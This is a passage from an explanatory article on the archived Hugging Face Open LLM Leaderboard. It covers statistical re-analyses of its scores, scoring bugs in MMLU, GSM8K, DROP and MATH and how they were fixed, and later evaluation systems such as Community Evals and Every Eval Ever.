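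This doesn't mean that adding layers to a model would improve its ARC score. Developers choose a model's depth, width and training data together, and fine-tuned models usually keep the dimensions of their base model, so a random forest can predict scores well just by identifying the base model. One sign of this is that Wang and colleagues could explain 77% of the variation in MMLU scores by looking up the most similar models, but only 54% with a linear regression. They report that their findings remained after they controlled for the developer's skill and the date, but the only way to be sure that a feature affects scores would be to train models that differ only in that feature.

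Release date mattered partly because smaller models came to match larger ones, a trend that Hugging Face also observed. In July 2023, an open model needed about 70 billion parameters to match GPT-3.5 on MMLU, as Llama 2 did. By May 2024, Yi-1.5 matched it with 9 billion. Developers had also increased training data from about 1 trillion tokens for the first LLaMA to roughly 15 trillion for the newest models that Wang and colleagues studied. Contamination may explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of it.

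### Re-scoring the rankings

Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, replaced the leaderboard's average with a factor score, which gives more weight to benchmarks that correlate more strongly with the others. In version 1, the top models stayed at the top, but many in the middle changed rank. However, a single factor fit the version 1 data poorly, with an RMSEA (a standard measure of misfit) of 0.304, where values above 0.08 count as poor. TruthfulQA had the least in common with the other tests.

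For version 2, Federiakin used the scores of 1,543 models from November 2024, before Hugging Face corrected the mathematics results in 2025. A single factor fitted these data better, with an RMSEA of 0.092 for normalised scores. Normalisation also raised the reliability of the factor scores from 0.58 to 0.79, where 1 would mean no measurement error.

A reliability of 0.79 still leaves a lot of uncertainty. By the usual formula, the standard error is √(1 − 0.79) = 0.46 standard deviations, so two models would have to be about 1.3 standard deviations apart before anyone could be 95% confident that one was better. Federiakin found that many models on the leaderboard did not differ significantly.

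But this is a strict standard, because factor analysis treats a skill that only one benchmark measures as error. The general factor explained only about a third of the variation in MATH scores, so someone choosing a model for mathematics would learn more from its MATH score than from its factor score.

### How many independent models?

The leaderboard's size makes its data look more informative than they are. Fifty models fine-tuned from the same base model have most of their training in common, so testing all 50 tells researchers much less than testing 50 unrelated models. Statisticians estimate how much less with this formula:

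effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

The effective sample size is n / (1 + (m − 1) × r), where n is the number of models, m is the number in each family and r is the correlation between models in the same family. Suppose that version 2's 4,576 models came in families of 50, with a correlation of 0.8. The effective sample size would be 4,576 / (1 + 49 × 0.8), or about 114. Each family would count as only about 1.24 independent models, and adding more variants would hardly help. This hypothetical example shows why a tiny p-value from thousands of models can be misleading. The problem is worst for claims about models in general. When comparing models within a family, their close relationship can help.

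Ilić and Gignac tried to reduce this problem by removing models that had similar names and the same number of parameters. Their results were much the same with 2,415, 1,599 or 591 models, so close copies probably didn't create the general factor. But names don't reliably show which models are related. Two models fine-tuned from Llama can have completely different names. The method could also match unrelated models, because it counted names as similar if up to 20 single-character edits could turn one into the other, which is true of any two names with 20 characters or fewer. Ruan and colleagues avoided most of the problem by using only base models, but this left them with a much smaller sample.

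The models weren't a random sample either, because people chose which ones to submit and sometimes removed them later. Three months after Ilić and Gignac downloaded their data, 264 of the models had disappeared from the site. Selection can also create false patterns. If people submit only models with a high average, a model that is weak on one test has to be strong on another to reach that average, which makes the two skills look opposed. Federiakin found a small negative correlation between IFEval and MuSR after accounting for the general factor, and suggested that fine-tuning for one might harm the other, but selective submission could also produce this correlation.

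Contamination can distort the correlations between benchmarks in either direction. Training on the questions from one benchmark weakens its correlation with the others, while training on several benchmarks at once can look like a rise in general ability.

The data include no closed models, which limits what researchers can learn from them about the most capable systems. Federiakin saw scores level off among the largest models and suggested that increasing model size was bringing diminishing gains. But the leaderboard had few very large models, and some of them did unexpectedly badly. The data also end in March 2025, so researchers can't use them to tell whether any of these patterns hold for current models.

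## Scoring errors, corrections and the systems that followed

Studies of the archive depend on its scores being right, but several times the scores were wrong. Testing every model the same way made the results reproducible, but if the harness marked a correct answer as wrong, it did so every time.

### LLaMA, Falcon and three versions of MMLU

When Falcon 40B overtook LLaMA in 2023, users noticed that LLaMA's MMLU scores on the leaderboard were far below those in Meta's paper. In the forum thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, one user pointed out that Hugging Face was using an old version of the harness, and that a newer version raised the scores of LLaMA-based models by about 5 points on average.

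Hugging Face then ran eight models through three programs for MMLU: Stanford's HELM, the January 2023 version of EleutherAI's harness, and the original code from the benchmark's creators at the University of California, Berkeley. All three used the same questions, with five worked examples before each one, but they had slightly different prompts and different rules for what counted as the model's answer.

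| Program | Prompt | What counted as the answer | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Names the subject, then gives the question and options | The most probable of the letters A to D | 63.6 | 55.8 |
| HELM | Adds "Question:" before the question | The letter the model generated; any other output was wrong | 63.7 | 57.1 |
| Harness | Leaves out the subject and adds "Question:" and "Choices:" | The most probable full answer, meaning the letter and its text | 48.8 | 52.7 |

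Falcon led LLaMA by 3.9 points on the harness but trailed it by 7.8 points with the original code. Some weaker models scored higher on the harness than with the original code. Falcon-7B, for example, dropped from 35.0 to 25.4 with the original code, barely above the 25 expected from guessing.

This comparison can't show how much each difference contributed, because the programs differed in several ways at once. Users in the thread also blamed a fault in how the harness split text into tokens, which seemed to affect only LLaMA models. EleutherAI's contributors changed the harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face reran all the models. This made the leaderboard's MMLU scores comparable with published ones, but didn't settle which rule measures knowledge best.

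### Answers cut short

GSM8K required models to write out their solutions, but the version 1 harness stopped them as soon as they produced a colon. In *Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method*, a user gave an example in which a model had to average three typing speeds. The model wrote that it would add the speeds and divide by 3, followed by a colon, and the harness stopped it before the calculation. Without that stop, the model reached the right answer, 52.

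A maintainer replied that Hugging Face had kept EleutherAI's rule despite its flaws so that anyone could reproduce the results exactly. EleutherAI had since changed the rule, but retesting more than 6,000 models would have taken more computing power than Hugging Face had. The fault remained until version 2 of the leaderboard replaced the benchmark.

DROP, a reading test that Hugging Face added in autumn 2023, lasted only a few weeks. Models had to read a passage and count, sort or calculate something from it. Their F1 score measured how well the words in their answer matched those in the correct one. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on the leaderboard's other tests.

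In the thread *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023), a user called binhtang found one reason by reading Mistral 7B's output. The model had correctly answered "10", but then imitated the worked examples by starting a new passage, about a basketball team. The harness let it write until the first full stop and scored the whole text. Extra words lower F1 sharply. If an answer contains one correct word and nine others, its precision is 0.1 and its recall is 1, which gives:

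F1 = 2 × 0.1 × 1 / (0.1 + 1) = 0.18, or 18 out of 100

Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard: DROP deep dive* (2023) found two more problems. Stopping at a full stop also cut decimals short, so 12.25 became 12. And the harness converted the correct answer "10" to "10.0" but failed to convert a model's "10" if a line break followed it, so the two didn't match and Mistral's correct answer would have scored zero.

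As a test, Hugging Face cut the saved answers at the first line break, and the new scores agreed well with the other benchmarks. But this couldn't restore text that was missing because generation had stopped too early. A proper correction would have required rerunning more than half of the examples, and the update that introduced DROP and two other benchmarks had already taken eight years of GPU time. The harness had also followed DROP's official code closely, so someone would first have had to write a better scoring method. Hugging Face removed DROP instead.

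### Marking mathematics

Version 2 had a similar problem with MATH Level 5. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes three steps in the old scoring, each of which could reject a correct answer:

1. The scorer extracted the answer by looking for a fixed sentence: "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." One model ended with "he has \boxed{5} cars", using a standard command for drawing a box around a result, and the scorer found no answer.
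2. SymPy, a software library for algebra, converted the extracted text into a mathematical expression. It reduced the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 to just 0.
3. The scorer compared the expression with the official answer. It treated "k = 1" and "1" as different.

In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced this scorer with its own tool, Math-Verify, and re-scored all 3,751 models submitted to version 2. The average MATH score rose by 4.66 points, or about 61 problems out of 1,324. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled because these models usually put their answers in boxes. The top four models overall kept their places, but some others rose by 200 or more places.

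MATH was one of six benchmarks, so the correction added only about 0.8 points to the average model's overall score. A model that gained 30 points on MATH gained 5 overall, more than four times RYS-XLarge's improvement over its parent model.

The old scorer had some justification, since the worked examples showed the required sentence and a model that didn't use it had failed to follow a pattern. But the benchmark was supposed to measure mathematics, and IFEval already tested whether models followed instructions. Math-Verify also involves judgement, since it accepts 0.333333 for 1/3, which a strict examiner might reject.

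### How people found the faults

Because the models' answers were public, binhtang could diagnose the DROP problem from a single example. Hugging Face found the mathematics faults after noticing that Qwen models scored much lower than their developer had reported. One user said they had raised the same issue earlier. The developers' own figures for both LLaMA and Qwen were more accurate than the leaderboard's.

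Open results made faults easier to find, but not always easy to fix. A better scorer can mark a model's answer again if the full text is on file, but someone has to rerun the model if the harness cut the answer short. People were most likely to notice faults that produced absurd scores, so a rule that lowered some models' scores by 2 points each could have gone unnoticed for years.

### The order of the options

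The order in which a harness presents answer options can affect the ranking, even if the harness has no bugs. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models from 2023 on three MMLU subjects using EleutherAI's harness. They rewrote questions that had options such as "all of the above", then shuffled the options. Five models changed rank. Yi-6B lost 8.3 points and fell from third to ninth, while Llama-2-13B-chat rose from ninth to fifth.

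The three subjects have only about 300 questions between them, so each score has a standard error of nearly 3 points and chance could explain the smaller moves. But the researchers also ran experiments on all 14,042 MMLU questions, where chance matters much less, and some models moved by up to eight places. In these experiments they replaced the letters A to D with rare symbols, for example, or always put the correct answer in the same position. They also tried scoring each option without showing the model the others, which changes the test much more.

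These models are now old, so the results don't show how sensitive current ones are. A leaderboard could reduce the effect by putting each option in each position and averaging the scores, but a four-option test would then take four times as much compute. Alzahrani and colleagues recommended showing the model all the options and comparing the probabilities it assigns to their texts, adjusted for length. That is similar to the harness's old MMLU rule, which Hugging Face had abandoned after the dispute over LLaMA.

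### Credit for "I don't know"

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with any chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at OpenAI, argued that developers who optimise for such tests produce models that confidently state falsehoods. They listed all six benchmarks in version 2 of the leaderboard among those that give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

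How far this argument applies depends on the scoring method. It applies directly to MATH Level 5, where models write their answers, although a blind guess at a competition problem is rarely right. On the four benchmarks scored by option probabilities, a model couldn't abstain, because the harness always picked one of the options. Caution neither lowered nor raised a model's score, so the score couldn't distinguish a cautious model from one that bluffed. The argument hardly applies to IFEval, because following an instruction rarely depends on knowing a fact.

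Kalai and colleagues proposed telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points, so a model with 80% confidence has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 and should abstain.

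This penalty would remove the reward for guessing but make scoring errors more harmful. The old MATH scorer gave no points for a correct answer in a box, and with this penalty the model could have lost 9 points. Kalai and colleagues didn't measure how much current scoring rules contribute to false statements, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Community Evals

In February 2026, almost a year after closing the leaderboard, Hugging Face launched a system that collects scores from others instead of running the tests itself. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) reported that papers, model pages and testing sites gave different results for the same models, a problem similar to one the leaderboard's founders had found in 2023.

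Each score is stored in a text file alongside the model. According to Hugging Face's documentation, *Evaluation Results*, the file must name the benchmark and task and give the score, while the date, the source and notes on the setup are optional. The benchmark's page collects these scores into a leaderboard, and a second file there specifies how to run the test. Anyone can propose a score for any model, and it appears with a "community" badge while the proposal is open. A "verified" badge means the test ran on Hugging Face's computing service using Inspect AI, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

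Model authors can close a proposal or hide a result on their own, and the people who maintain a benchmark can remove a model from its table if they dispute the score. On the old leaderboard, Hugging Face published the results, and developers had to ask for an entry to be removed. The site keeps a history of changes, so a determined reader may be able to find what is missing, but someone who only looks at the table won't know. Being able to hide results makes it easier for developers to test many variants and show only the best one.

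Community Evals makes scattered scores easier to find and trace, but Hugging Face acknowledged that it won't stop saturation or training on test questions. A verified run with a bad stopping rule would also still give an inaccurate score. The new tables show only base models unless a benchmark's maintainers change the setting, which makes them much less useful to the hobbyists whose fine-tuned and merged models filled the old leaderboard.

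### Every Eval Ever

A score is easier to interpret if it comes with a description of the test. Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, provides a standard format for this. As Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, explain, each record gives:

- who ran the test and whether they developed the model
- which model they tested and how they accessed it
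- settings such as the temperature, which controls randomness, and the stopping rules
- what the score measures and whether higher is better
- optionally, the prompt, output and score for every question

Batzner and colleagues give the example of LLaMA-65B, whose MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 would both stay in the database, each with the name of the program that produced it. If someone finds an error, they add a corrected record and link it to the old one, so earlier studies remain reproducible. By May 2026 the database had more than 200,000 results, including those from version 2 of the leaderboard.

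With this format, users in 2023 could have seen that the LLaMA scores weren't comparable, but not which was better. The maintainers don't decide between valid tests that give different results. For faults like those in DROP and MATH, the outputs for individual questions are the useful part. Batzner and colleagues showed this by repeating some published HELM tests. On one reasoning benchmark, the published outputs of the model Pythia were empty and had scored zero, while their run produced text and some correct answers.

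Many records lack the details needed for such checks, and a standard format can show what is missing but can't supply it. On average across 31 reporting formats, only 23% of records gave the temperature. In about 98% of all test runs, the service used to run the model was missing or unknown.

A converter now copies scores for four benchmarks from Every Eval Ever to Community Evals, with a link back to the full record, and flags cases where a different score is already there. The EvalEval Coalition describes it in *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, a guide co-written by Nathan Habib, who had helped run the old leaderboard.

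### Hidden and rotating tests

None of this stops developers from training on public test questions. *Brainstorming*, a post on the leaderboard's forum apparently written by one of the leaderboard's maintainers, proposed collecting 500 private questions from the community and using about 40 a month. Hugging Face would publish each batch after using it. If a model submitted in March did very well on the questions from January to March but badly on those from April onwards, it had probably been trained on the published ones.

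This would detect only large differences. With 40 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 8 points. Even between three months of old questions and three months of new ones, a gap would have to reach about 13 points to be statistically significant. Version 2 used public benchmarks instead.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) questioned how much keeping tests private helps. They studied 60 benchmarks, including many that major developers use, and judged 29 to be highly saturated. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. Akhtar and Reuel's (2026) slides on the study list the protective effect of private tests as a myth.

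That claim is too strong, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Saturation is also a different problem from contamination. Models can saturate a private test without its questions leaking, by getting better at the task, as may have happened on the Korean leaderboard.

The count of 29 also depends on how the researchers measured saturation. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get R, then calculated an index:

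saturation = exp(−R²)

A saturation index near 1 means that the top models are too close to tell apart. But to stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root, so they calculated the error for a test with 1,324 questions as if it had about 36. If the best and fifth-best models scored 52.5% and 47.5% on that test, the index would be 0.83, which counts as high saturation. With the real number of questions, it would be about 0.001, which counts as very low. Only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category when the researchers used the full number, although the order of the benchmarks changed little.

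They still recommend rotating hidden questions, using larger tests and publishing margins of error. Rotation limits how long developers can train on the same questions, and harder replacements can delay saturation. But secrecy makes scoring faults harder to find, because outsiders can't compare the questions with the models' answers. Publishing each batch afterwards, as the forum proposal suggested, would let users check the scoring, but only after the scores had been used.
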